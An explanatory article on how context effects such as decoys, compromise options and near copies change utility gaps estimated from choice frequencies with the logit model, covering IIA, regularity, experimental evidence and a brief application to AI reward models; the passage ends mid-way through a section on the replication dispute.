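# Context effects in inferred preference strength: how the options shown change estimated utility gaps

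## How choices are turned into measures of preference strength

Context effects are changes in how people choose between two options when other options are shown alongside them. For example, a shopper who usually takes the cheaper of two cameras may take it less often once a third camera is added. Economists, psychologists and AI developers often estimate how strongly a person prefers one option to another from how reliably the person picks it, so when context changes that reliability, it also changes the estimate.

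### Ordinal and cardinal value

An ordinal value is a place in a ranking, such as tea above coffee and coffee above milk. A cardinal value is a number whose differences are meaningful, so the gap between tea and coffee can be twice the gap between coffee and milk. Temperature scales are an example. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but on both scales the rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice the rise from 30 to 40 °C.

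A person picking for herself from a list needs only a ranking, but anyone balancing the wishes of several people also needs to know how strong each preference is. Suppose two friends slightly prefer the Thai restaurant and a third strongly prefers the Italian one. Their rankings show a two-to-one majority for the Thai restaurant, but not whether the third friend's loss outweighs the other two's small gains. Weighing the gains against the loss requires cardinal values, which measure the strength of each friend's preferences, and a decision about how one friend's unit compares with another's.

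The obvious way to get such values is to ask people, but Noguchi and Stewart (2018), drawing on work in psychophysics, note in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* that people are good at judging which of two things they prefer and bad at judging how much more they prefer it. A driver can say that a Mercedes is more comfortable than a Toyota without knowing whether it is 1.7 times as comfortable. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method instead derives cardinal values from choices between gambles, but their theory assumes that a person faced with the same options always makes the same choice.

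People don't always choose the same way between the same options, and Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, used this inconsistency to measure preference strength. They looked for numbers u such that a person picks a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d). They showed that such numbers exist if the set of options is rich enough to have no gaps and the choice frequencies obey one further rule: whenever a is picked over b at least as often as c over d, a is also picked over c at least as often as b over d. The numbers are then unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature. Choice frequencies can therefore yield cardinal values without gambles.

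An example from *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly why choice frequency should track preference strength. A person chooses among four QR codes and receives one euro for every black square in the chosen code. The codes have 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares. With no time to look, she picks on appearance or habit, and her choices reveal nothing about what the codes are worth to her. With unlimited time, she counts correctly and always takes the code with 248. Her choices then reveal only her ranking, because she would take that code just as reliably if it had 243 squares or 400. With limited time, she samples a few squares and makes mistakes, more often when two codes are close. Three research assistants who had ten minutes to count the squares came back with three different sets of totals. An observer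 can learn about the distances between the codes only from such mistakes.

### The logit model and the utility gap

To turn frequencies into numbers, an analyst needs a formula that links the two. The usual one is the logit model. Call the options shown together when a person makes a choice the choice set, C, and write P(x|C) for the probability that the person picks x from it. The model gives each option a utility u and sets

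P(x|C) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(z)), where the sum runs over every option z in C.

An option's share of choices is its exponentiated utility divided by the sum of the exponentiated utilities of all the options shown. This formula is the Luce choice rule, named after the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats this rule and the multinomial logit model as the same thing. Machine learning researchers call it softmax, and when there are only two options it is the Bradley-Terry model.

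Inverting it takes one step. Divide P(x|C) by P(y|C), and the sums cancel. Take the natural logarithm, and what remains is

u(x) − u(y) = ln( P(x|C) / P(y|C) ).

The right-hand side is the utility gap between x and y in C. An analyst can compute it from observed shares whether or not the logit model correctly describes the person's choices. The gap equals the difference between two fixed numbers only if the model is correct.

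Suppose someone picks x over y 70 per cent of the time. The estimated utility gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If the split is 90 to 10, the gap is ln(90/10), or 2.20, which makes the second preference about 2.6 times as strong as the first. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a gap of 1 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. The gaps should also be additive. If the person also picks y over z 70 per cent of the time, x should lead z by 1.69, so the person should pick x over z about 84 per cent of the time. Choices that clearly departed from this prediction would show that the gaps are not differences on a single scale.

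The measure works poorly near certainty. Going from 90 to 99 per cent adds 2.40 to the gap, more than going from indifference to 90 per cent. Someone who picks x in 99 of 100 trials has a gap of 4.60, and one more pick of y would reduce it to 3.89. At 100 out of 100, the gap is infinite. Davidson and Marschak had the same problem with their own scheme. A person always chooses six cents over five, and a large sum of money over nothing. Under their scheme, equal choice frequencies mean equal differences in utility, so the extra cent would add as much utility as the large sum. They called this conclusion "intuitively absurd" and, because they had no fix ready, excluded such pairs from their experiments.

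The logit model is often written with a scale parameter μ that multiplies every utility and is larger when choice is less noisy. Bierlaire points out in *Note on the scale parameter* that choice data identify only the product of μ and the utilities, so analysts commonly set μ to 1. A utility gap is therefore a difference in value relative to the noise in the person's choices. If the noise falls by a factor of 2.6, a 70 to 30 split becomes 90 to 10, even if the person cares no more about the outcome than before. The noise might fall because she slept better or had longer to think. The ratio between two gaps can be meaningful when both come from one person under steady conditions. Comparing gaps between two people also requires assuming that both choose with equal noise, or measuring the noise in each independently.

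Measured preference strength can reflect initial bias as well as noise. People often lean towards an option before they have thought about it, and that lean adds to the log of the choice ratio just as value does. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* corrects for this by subtracting the gap that existed before deliberation from the gap after it, and counts only the change as strength of preference. This works in a laboratory, where an experimenter can observe choices at several time limits, but a shop's sales records seldom allow it.

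### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the logit model the gap between x and y depends on nothing but u(x) and u(y). The formal name for this property is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. As Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it, IIA holds if for any two options x and y, and any choice sets A and B that contain both,

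P(x|A) / P(y|A) = P(x|B) / P(y|B).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the utility gap in A on the left and the gap in B on the right. Two positive numbers are equal exactly when their logarithms are equal, so IIA is equivalent to a constant utility gap as long as no probability is zero.

Luce reached it from another direction in the 1950s. Under his choice axiom, if a set A contains a smaller set B that includes x, the probability of choosing x from A equals the probability that the choice from A falls in B, times the probability of choosing x from B. This is equivalent to constant ratios. Luce also proved that IIA implies the logit model if no option has zero probability. Any option r can serve as a reference with a utility of zero, and u(x) is then the gap between x and r when only those two are offered. In a set that contains x, y and r, the gap between x and y is u(x) − u(y), because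 logarithms of ratios subtract. Under IIA, the gap is the same in every other set that contains x and y. Since the probabilities must sum to one, these gaps determine the logit formula.

IIA lets an analyst infer a great deal from very little data. Seshadri and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses among three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, these also determine every pairwise probability, so the person should choose the first option over the second eight times in nine, a utility gap of 2.08. Without IIA, they are compatible with any pairwise probabilities, and the person might always choose the second option over the first when only those two are offered.

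Two other conditions are also called IIA. In Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about combining many people's rankings into one, IIA requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each member ranks x and y. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, it requires that if the parties would settle on an agreement, they would still settle on it after some of the other possible agreements are removed. From here on, IIA refers only to Luce's condition, which is about a single chooser's choice probabilities.

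Luce thought of his axiom as a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle and called it a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) made the link exact, using a condition that Arrow stated for an individual's choices rather than the one in his theorem. It proved that a person satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when the options she ever picks from a set are the best ones by some fixed ranking, and the ratios between how often she picks each of those best options stay the same when other options are removed. Measures of preference strength rely on the second requirement, which is considerably stronger than having a consistent ranking.

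### Regularity and random utility models

Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. It requires that adding an option to a choice set never raises the probability of choosing an option already in it. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) traces the condition to work by Block and Marschak in 1960. The logit model satisfies regularity because a new option enlarges the sum in the denominator, which lowers the probability of choosing each existing option. But regularity also allows these probabilities to fall by different proportions, which changes the estimated utility gap.

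Regularity holds in all random utility models, a large family of models in which a person's utility for each option varies from occasion to occasion. On each occasion, the model draws one utility per option from a distribution that does not depend on the choice set, and the person picks the option with the highest draw. Whatever the distribution, if x has the highest draw in a set of four options, it still has the highest draw after one of the other three is removed. Every draw in which x is chosen from the larger set is therefore also one in which it is chosen from the smaller set, so x cannot be chosen more often from the larger set.

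In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value plus independent, normally distributed noise. His model and the logit model make almost identical predictions for choices between two options. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, considered choices among three options in models where the noise is independent and has the same shape for every option. He showed that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds in these models only if the noise follows the double exponential distribution. Pairwise choices do not single out that distribution, so even if they fit the logit model perfectly, the estimated utility gaps might change when a third option is added.

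Yellott also offered a reason to expect IIA. If someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical copies of each, it seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Within Thurstone's framework, only double exponential noise guarantees this, and IIA follows. The best-known counterexample to IIA, which Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer credit to the economist Gérard Debreu, copies only one of the options. A traveller is equally likely to choose either option from any pair among a red bus, a yellow bus and a train. When all three are available, she may well choose the train more often than either bus. For example, she might want a train on half of all days and a bus of either colour on the other half. The train then keeps its 50 per cent share and each bus gets 25 per cent, whereas the logit model would require each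 of the three to get a third. Her choices fit a valid random utility model, and adding an option never made another more likely to be chosen, yet the gap between the train and the red bus has gone from 0 to 0.69.

A shift in the utility gap when the options change refutes the logit model, but another random utility model with stable tastes may still explain it. If adding an option makes people choose an existing one more often, no random utility model can explain the result.

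### Reward models, and the question of which gap

The same arithmetic is now used to train many AI systems. A reward model is a model trained on recorded choices to give each output of an AI system a score. Usually, a human annotator sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training then adjusts the scores until the logit formula, with scores in place of utilities, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the scores to train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The difference between two scores is an estimated utility gap. It usually pools the choices of many annotators, so a 70 to 30 split gives a gap of 0.85 whether each annotator wavers or the annotators firmly disagree with one another.

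Estimating preference strength this way assumes that two options have a single utility gap. Noguchi and Stewart describe three context effects that have driven much of the research on choices among several options: the decoy effect (which they call the attraction effect), the compromise effect and the similarity effect. In each, adding a third option changes how often people choose one of the original two over the other. Suppose someone's estimated gap between x and y is 0.85 when the two appear alone and 2.20 when a third option is present. Both figures are calculated correctly, and the logit model gives no reason to treat the pair as neutral and the larger set as distorted, since a pair is also a choice set. If the gap changes with the choice set, it is unclear which gap is the person's.

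## What decoy, compromise and similarity effects do to a utility gap

A third option can change the utility gap between two others, and the size and direction of the change depend on how its attributes compare with theirs. For example, two six-packs of beer might differ only in price and in a quality rating out of 100. One costs $1.80 and scores 50, and the other costs $2.60 and scores 70. The first is cheaper and the second is rated higher, so the choice depends on whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents. The decoy, compromise and similarity effects each involve adding a third beer at a different position relative to these two.

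| Third beer | Price | Quality | Position | Which beer usually gains on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 | Same price as the $1.80 beer, lower quality | The $1.80 beer |
| Extreme | $3.40 | 90 | Dearer and better than both | The $2.60 beer, now in the middle |
| Near copy | $2.65 | 71 | Almost identical to the $2.60 beer | The $1.80 beer |

The gains in the last column are relative. One beer gains on the other if the ratio of their shares moves in its favour, even if both lose customers to the added option.

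### The decoy effect

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. In the standard experiment, the target dominates the decoy but the competitor does not. The decoy effect, which marketing researchers also call the asymmetric dominance effect, is the shift in choices towards the target when the decoy is added to the set.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, illustrate the decoy effect with two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose Paris and 30 per cent London. The organiser then adds a second London trip, identical but without coffee, and 40 per cent of people now choose London with coffee. If nobody takes the trip without coffee, the split between the original two is 60 to 40, and the utility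 gap between them falls from 0.85 to 0.41. If the gap is read as preference strength, this drop would mean that people now prefer Paris to London about half as strongly, although neither trip has changed.

Those numbers are invented, but Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, first demonstrated the effect with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. The first two beers in the table above, and the decoy, come from their materials. The target's share was higher with a decoy than without one in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain was 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent, so it overtook its rival, and its utility gap went from −0.24 to at least 0.66. The gain was about 13 points when the decoy matched the target on its strong attribute and was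 worse on its weak one, like the $1.80 beer that scores 40. It was only about 4 points when the decoy matched the target on its weak attribute and was worse on its strong one, such as a $2.20 beer that scores 50.

A decoy can widen or narrow the utility gap, depending on which option it is placed beside. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, offered students a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer with a rating of 75. With only these two on offer, 69 per cent chose the $2.80 beer, a gap of 0.80 in its favour. A second group also saw a $3.10 beer that was no better than the $2.80 one. In that group, 77 per cent chose the $2.80 beer and 19 per cent chose the $1.90 beer, which widened the gap to 1.40. A third group instead saw a $2.20 beer that was no better than the $1.90 one, and the $2.80 beer led by only 55 per cent to 43, a gap of 0.25. The preference estimated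 from the second group alone would therefore be nearly six times as strong as that estimated from the third group alone.

The effect also appears when people choose between a product and money. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky told students that some of them, drawn at random, would receive $6 and could trade it for a pen. When the only pen was an elegant Cross, 36 per cent said they would trade. When the researchers added an unattractive pen, 2 per cent chose it, but the share who wanted the Cross rose to 46 per cent. The gap in favour of cash fell from 0.58 to 0.12. This study alone is weak evidence, because the ten-point rise was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

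### The compromise effect

A compromise effect is a shift towards an option that becomes the middle one when an extreme option is added. The added option may offer more quality for more money, whereas a decoy is worse than another option in the set. Simonson predicted the effect and tested it on apartments, calculators, calculator batteries, mouthwashes and televisions. An option's share was on average 17.5 points larger when it was in the middle, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant.

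The best-known demonstration, by Simonson and Tversky, used 35 mm Minolta cameras, with pictures, descriptions and prices from a real catalogue. A group of 106 people split evenly between a basic camera at $169.99 and a better one at $239.99. When a second group of 115 could also choose a top model at $469.99, 22 per cent took the basic camera, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the top one. The estimated utility gap between the middle and basic cameras rose from 0 to 0.95. Someone who saw only the first group's choices would conclude that people were indifferent between the two cameras, while someone who saw only the second group's would infer a fairly clear preference for the middle one, equivalent to choosing it over the basic camera 72 per cent of the time.

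When the top model was added, the basic camera lost more than half its share and the middle one lost nothing, although common sense suggests that a top model should take most of its buyers from the camera closest to it in price and features. People may have learned something about the camera market from seeing the top model. Simonson and Tversky tested this in a further study by having participants review five cameras, including these three, before choosing from the set of two or the set of three, and the result was the same.

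An extreme option can have this effect even if nobody can buy it. In Simonson's battery study, people chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent chance. With nothing else on display, 57 per cent chose the 12-hour battery, a gap of 0.28 in its favour. A second group also saw a 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, marked as unavailable. This put the 12-hour battery in the middle, and its share rose to 66 per cent and its gap to 0.66. A third group instead saw an unavailable 16-hour battery, which put the 14-hour one in the middle. The 12-hour battery's share fell to 40 per cent and its gap to −0.41. All three groups could choose only the same two batteries, so the added ones changed the gap without taking any share themselves. Simonson and Tversky found less consistent effects for unavailable options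 that dominated an available one, which sometimes helped the dominated option, sometimes hurt it and sometimes did nothing.

Adding a middle option can also change the gap between the two extremes. When people chose between a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a $149.99 Sony, 51 per cent chose the Emerson and 49 per cent the Sony. When Simonson and Tversky added a $64.99 Sony, the Emerson's share fell to 9 per cent, while the $149.99 Sony's fell only to 43 per cent. The gap between the $149.99 Sony and the Emerson rose from −0.04 to 1.56. Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern for dental insurance, binoculars and computers, and called it polarization: people avoided the lowest quality in a set of three but did not mind the highest price.

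### The similarity effect

A similarity effect occurs when a near copy of one option is added to the set and takes most of its share from that option, so the dissimilar option gains relative to the one copied. The previous section described a traveller whose wishes varied from day to day, but in a population the effect can occur even if each person's preferences stay fixed.

Suppose a town has 100 commuters, each with a fixed ranking of the ways to get to work. Sixty prefer any bus to the train, and forty prefer the train to any bus. At first all the buses are red, so 60 people take the red bus and 40 take the train, a gap of 0.41 in favour of the red bus. The company then introduces blue buses on the same route, and half of the bus riders, who slightly prefer blue, switch to them. Now 30 people take the red bus, 30 take the blue bus and 40 take the train, so the gap between the red bus and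 the train is −0.29, in favour of the train. The gap changed sign because the blue bus is nearly identical to the red bus and split the bus riders between them. No one's preferences changed, and all 60 bus riders would still take a red bus over the train.

*An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, explains that the psychologist Amos Tversky designed a model called elimination by aspects in 1972 specifically to account for the similarity effect. In this model, a person picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. Suppose she is choosing between a train and two similar buses. If the first feature is "runs on rails", she chooses the train immediately. If it is "stops outside my house", both buses may remain, and her choice between them then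 depends on a feature that only one of them has, such as its colour. Very similar options therefore compete mainly with each other.

The similarity and compromise effects have opposite effects on the middle option's share when the added option lies beyond it. If the two options are close, the new one should take share from the middle one, but it also makes the middle one a compromise, which should increase its share. Cai and Pleskac (2025), in *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments*, show that the regions where the two effects should occur overlap, so the added option's position does not always determine which effect to expect.

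In a petrol study by Simonson and Tversky, a six-cent difference in the price of the middle grade changed whether adding a more expensive grade raised or lowered the utility gap between the middle grade and the cheapest. The cheapest grade, 87 octane, cost $1.01 a gallon, and the most expensive, 93 octane, cost $1.21. For groups offered the middle grade, 90 octane, at $1.08, three cents below the midpoint of those prices, adding 93 octane raised the gap from 0.45 to 0.86. For groups offered it at $1.14, three cents above the midpoint, adding 93 octane lowered the gap from −0.32 to −0.74. The groups had only 50 to 61 people each. Across this study and a similar one with computers, all eight shifts went in the predicted direction, but only three were statistically significant.

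### Which conditions each effect breaks

All three effects break IIA, but they differ in what else they rule out.

The similarity effect violates IIA but need not violate any weaker condition. The commuters' choices, like the traveller's, fit a random utility model in which each draw picks one commuter and uses that person's ranking. Elimination by aspects describes the choice process differently, but Tversky proved that its choice probabilities also fit a random utility model.

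A compromise effect can also fit a random utility model, but only if people have rather odd tastes. Suppose adding the top camera had changed the shares from an even split to exactly 25, 50 and 25 per cent. If each person's ranking is fixed, the middle camera has kept all its buyers, so everyone who buys the top model must have switched from the basic one. A quarter of the population must therefore like the top camera best, the basic one second and the middle one least. Simonson and Tversky derive the betweenness inequality from fixed values and assumptions they consider very plausible: when an extreme option joins a set, the middle option should lose relatively more than the opposite extreme. The compromise effect violates this inequality but, as they point out, need not violate regularity.

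In the actual camera data, the middle camera's own share rose from 50 to 57 per cent, which violates regularity. A seven-point difference between two groups of this size could easily arise by chance, but the change in the relative share of the two original cameras was too large to arise easily by chance. The study is therefore good evidence against IIA and the betweenness inequality, but weak evidence against regularity.

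Decoy effects are different because almost nobody chooses the decoy. Shares must add up to 100 per cent, so if the added option takes no share and the ratio between the original two changes, one of them must have gained. In the trip example, London's share rises from 30 to 40 per cent. This increase violates regularity, which rules out every random utility model. Huber and colleagues cite Luce, who wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. They suggest that earlier tests missed the violation because the added options were good enough to take a substantial share, which hid any gain by the others.

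Regularity can fail even when the added option takes some share. Simonson and Tversky offered a small Emerson microwave oven and a larger Panasonic, both at 35 per cent off, and 43 per cent of people chose the Panasonic. When they added a still larger Panasonic at 10 per cent off, 13 per cent chose it, but the first Panasonic's share rose to 60 per cent. Its estimated utility gap over the Emerson rose from −0.28 to 0.80.

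Dominated options are also hard to fit on a single utility scale when people see only two options at a time, as Huber and colleagues explain. Nobody should choose the decoy, a $1.80 beer that scores 40, over the $1.80 beer that scores 50, so the utility gap between them is infinite. Some people would choose the decoy over the $2.60 beer because it is cheaper, so that gap is finite. If gaps add up as in the logit model, the $1.80 beer that scores 50 must be infinitely better than the $2.60 beer. But people choose both, so that gap must also be finite, and no set of utilities fits all three comparisons.

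A person can break regularity without being confused. Huber and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologists Ruth Corbin and A. A. J. Marley, in which a diner never orders the most expensive main course. If the restaurant adds a more expensive dish, the one that used to be the most expensive becomes acceptable, so she is more likely to order it. She follows her rule consistently, but what a dish is worth to her depends on what else is on the menu. Huber and colleagues thought their own results were more surprising because people had no obvious reason to use such a rule when choosing among the beers or cars.

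*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, found that all three effects reliably change the relative shares of the original options, but that decoy and compromise effects only weakly change an option's own share. The evidence against a constant utility gap is therefore stronger than the evidence against random utility models.

### Pooled gaps and one person's preference strength

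Most of these experiments compared one group of people who saw two options with another group who saw three, and each person chose once from a given set. The resulting gap describes a population and can change even if no individual's gap does, so it doesn't necessarily measure the preference strength of a typical member.

Pooling the choices of people who each satisfy IIA can produce what looks like a mild compromise effect. In a hypothetical example, Ann and Ben choose many times between a basic camera and a middle one. Ann takes the basic camera 80 per cent of the time and Ben takes the middle one 80 per cent of the time, so their utility gaps are 1.39 in opposite directions. Their pooled choices split evenly, which gives a gap of 0. When a top model is added, Ann's choices become 40 per cent basic, 10 per cent middle and 50 per cent top, while Ben never takes the top model and his choices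 stay the same. Between the basic and middle cameras, each person still favours the same one by four to one. But the pooled shares are now 30 per cent basic, 45 per cent middle and 25 per cent top, and the pooled gap has moved from 0 to 0.41 in favour of the middle camera. The gap moves because the top model replaces half of Ann's choices, so Ben's choices count for more in the comparison between the other two.

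Davis-Stober and colleagues note that a population's choice probabilities are a mixture of its members' probabilities. A mixture can violate IIA even when no member does, but it can't violate regularity unless some member does. If adding an option makes no individual more likely to choose an existing one, the average probability of choosing it can't rise either. So, provided that the groups are comparable and the result isn't due to chance, a rise in the target's share in a pooled experiment shows that the decoy made some people more likely to choose the target, but not how many people or by how much.

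Estimating one person's preference strength therefore requires data from that person, and one choice with the decoy and one without it are not enough. Huber and colleagues had 93 of their students repeat the task two weeks later with the decoys removed. Across all the product categories, the target won 53 per cent of the choices without a decoy. With one, the target won 56 per cent, the competitor 42 and the decoy 2, so the gap was 0.10 without the decoy and 0.30 with it. In 109 cases, a student chose the target on one occasion and the competitor on the other. In 69 of these, the student chose the target when the decoy was present, and in the other 40, when it was absent. The imbalance is evidence that decoys changed some people's choices, but the 40 cases show that people often switch for other reasons. One choice from each set can't show why a particular student switched or how large her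 utility gap is.

Repeating the same choices many times would solve that problem but could create others. Huber and colleagues found a smaller effect when they compared each student's own choices than when they compared groups, and suspected that some students had repeated what they chose two weeks earlier. Options from earlier questions can also change later answers. Simonson and Tversky offered people gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. Everyone ended up choosing from the same pairs, in which one more coupon cost $10 in cash. Those who had first chosen among gifts where a coupon cost $5 took the gift with more cash 73 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who had first seen a price of $15. These shares correspond to utility gaps of 0.99 and −0.12. A study that shows one person many choice sets must therefore vary the order of the sets, or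 it may attribute a shift to the current set when an earlier one caused it.

In an unpublished study that Simonson and Tversky describe, each participant saw the same pairs of bets twice, once with a third bet that the first one dominated and once with a third bet that the second one dominated. Participants knew that they would play one of the bets for money. Bets were on average 17 per cent more popular when they dominated another bet, so the effect persists when the same people face both sets and have money at stake. But this result is an average across people. Davis-Stober and colleagues report a different experiment that tested random utility separately for each of 141 participants, using choices from every possible subset of the options, and found strong evidence against it for only four of them.

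## How large and how reliable the effects are

In most of the original experiments, students chose once among a few invented products, each described by two numbers. Researchers have since tried other materials, collected hundreds of choices from each person and paid people according to how well they chose. Many of these later experiments also showed context effects, but often smaller ones, and some showed no effect or one in the opposite direction.

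### Context effects without products

In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) looked for the effects in a task unrelated to shopping. Students saw three black rectangles and picked the one with the largest area, so height and width took the place of price and quality. Two had equal areas but different shapes. In the decoy experiment, the third was a slightly smaller version of one of them. Fifty-three students each judged 720 sets. A quarter of the sets were fillers with an obvious right answer, and the researchers excluded four students who did badly on them.

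The remaining students chose the target over the competitor by 51 per cent to 46, a utility gap of 0.10. As in the original product experiments, the decoy worked best when it was worse than the target on the target's weaker dimension. With that kind of decoy, the target led by 56 per cent to 41 (a gap of 0.31) when it was one of the two rectangles and by 51 to 45 (a gap of 0.13) when it was the other. None of these gaps measures a preference, because the two rectangles were the same size and the students had no reason to prefer either.

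Separate groups of 62 and 63 students did the similarity and compromise versions of the task. The similarity effect was statistically significant, but the compromise effect just missed the usual threshold. In 2012, Trueblood had found all three effects in an inference task, where people draw a conclusion from evidence. The table shows the utility gap in favour of the option that the third one should help, calculated from choice shares that Trueblood and colleagues list. With no context effect, the gap would be about zero, because the third option was meant to help each of the two main options in half of the sets. Moving the third option from one side to the other changes the gap by about twice the figure shown.

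| Task | Decoy | Similarity | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing rectangles | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Inference from evidence | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Consumer goods (two studies) | – | – | 0.36 and 0.39 |

The effects therefore don't depend on brands, prices or a fear of wasting money, but their size varies several-fold with the task. They also vary between people. Between 59 and 69 per cent of the students leaned towards the target, depending on the kind of decoy, and the figures were 69 per cent for the similarity effect and 66 per cent for the compromise effect. If there were no effect, about half would lean that way by chance.

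### How the effects go together in one person

Each rectangle experiment used different students, so the results can't show whether someone who responds to decoys also responds to extreme options. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, measured all three effects in the same people, who earned bonuses for choosing consistently. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, a longer account of the same study, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 358 people online and asked them to guess the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs, seeing each photograph twice. Those whose guesses broadly agreed with an earlier group's then ranked sets of three houses by value for money, given a rent for each house. Each session had 530 sets, and most people did two sessions. The analysis covers the 189 people whose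 choices were clearly not random.

Each set had three houses. Two were equally good value by each person's own estimates, but one was cheap and modest and the other was expensive and attractive. The third could have any of 100 combinations of rent and quality, so it was sometimes a decoy, sometimes an extreme, sometimes a near copy and sometimes better than both. Because people ranked all three, the researchers could compare the original two even when people liked the third house best.

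People ranked the expensive house above the cheap one about 70 per cent of the time. Moving a decoy or an extreme option from one side to the other shifted this share by about 3 to 5 percentage points. At that starting level, this changes the utility gap by roughly 0.14 to 0.24. A third house also had an effect when it was better than one of the original two in both rent and quality, as people then ranked that original house above the other less often. There was no similarity effect on average.

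The decoy and compromise effects were strongly correlated across people, at 0.72, so the size of one accounts for about half the variation in the other. The similarity effect was negatively correlated with both, at −0.46 with the decoy effect and −0.59 with the compromise effect. This would make sense if some people favour a house when a similar one is also shown and others turn away from it. The first group would show a decoy effect and a reversed similarity effect. The average similarity effect of about zero therefore probably combines people who shift in opposite directions, which would mean that near copies still affect many individuals' choices.

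Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, report that several other studies found the same pattern of correlations. Someone who is prone to errors from decoys is usually also prone to errors from extreme options, so the two kinds of error won't reliably cancel out when one person's utilities are estimated from many choice sets.

A small brain-imaging study, *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, gives some idea of how much individuals differ. Sixteen people chose repeatedly among gambles, picking the target 57.3 per cent of the time and the competitor 40.8 per cent, a utility gap of 0.34. Individuals picked the target between about 43 and 72 per cent of the time. With the decoy picked about 1 per cent of the time, these shares correspond to gaps of roughly −0.3 and 1.0. Some of that spread is noise, but the average gap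 is clearly a poor guide to any one person's.

### People who have learned what they like

Context effects might occur only when people have no settled preferences and form them by comparing the options shown. If so, an analyst could avoid these effects by asking people only about things they know well. Liu and Trueblood tested this idea in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers chose among counting jobs, such as counting the circles among 12 objects four times, among 16 objects three times, or among 24 objects twice. In one block they did each job they chose, and in another they only chose. In the first experiment, 159 people remained after the researchers excluded the least accurate fifth.

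People did learn what they liked. Those who began by choosing jobs without doing them split almost evenly between the two main ones, one with more rounds of counting and one with fewer but harder rounds. Once they had to do the jobs they chose, about 66 per cent picked the one with fewer rounds, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.66.

The compromise effect was reversed, and it did not fade with this experience. Before people had to do the jobs they chose, 41 per cent chose the shorter job and 21 per cent the longer one when the third option was longer still, a utility gap of 0.67. When the third option was shorter still, the shares were 23 and 47 per cent, a gap of −0.71. A normal compromise effect would have helped the shorter job in the second case, where it was the middle option. With experience, the shares were 56 and 16 per cent in the first case and 21 and 32 per cent in the second,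 for gaps of 1.25 and −0.42. The difference between the gaps therefore grew from 1.38 to 1.67.

A simple explanation is that many people wanted as few rounds as possible, so they chose the shorter of the two main jobs unless an even shorter one was available. People with fixed rankings would produce this pattern, like the commuters who switched from red buses to blue ones. Fixed rankings also fit the finding that neither main job was ever more popular in a set of three than in the pair. The experiment is strong evidence that IIA can fail among people with learned preferences, but it doesn't show that the value they placed on a job changed with the options shown.

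Decoys also had a slightly reversed effect. In the group that began by only choosing, each job's share was about 10 percentage points lower with a decoy beside it than with a decoy beside its rival. With experience, the difference shrank to 1 point for one job and 4 for the other. It did not shrink in a pre-registered repeat with 157 people, for which the researchers had published their plan in advance, so learning may not reduce the effect.

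In a third experiment, 86 people chose among hypothetical light bulbs, chocolate eggs, cars, gambles and neighbourhoods. The two main options in each choice had the same numbers as the counting jobs. People couldn't try any of the options, yet the compromise effect was again reversed, with gaps of −0.33 to −0.83 against the middle option, and there was no reliable decoy effect. Experience with the options therefore can't explain the reversed effects. The attribute values may explain them, because they were nearly the same in all three experiments.

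### The replication dispute

Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) already described the results of tests of the decoy effect as mixed. The dispute sharpened in 2014, when the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two sets of failures to produce the effect. Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts, using 23 kinds of product and 73 different choice sets with decoys, and got 11 reliable effects, which they calculated was significantly fewer than studies of that statistical power should have found. If the effect did not exist, a 5 per cent significance threshold would still produce four or five significant results in 91 tests, about half of them in the wrong direction. The 11 successes therefore suggest that decoys sometimes work, but they don't justify expecting a decoy to work in an ordinary display.

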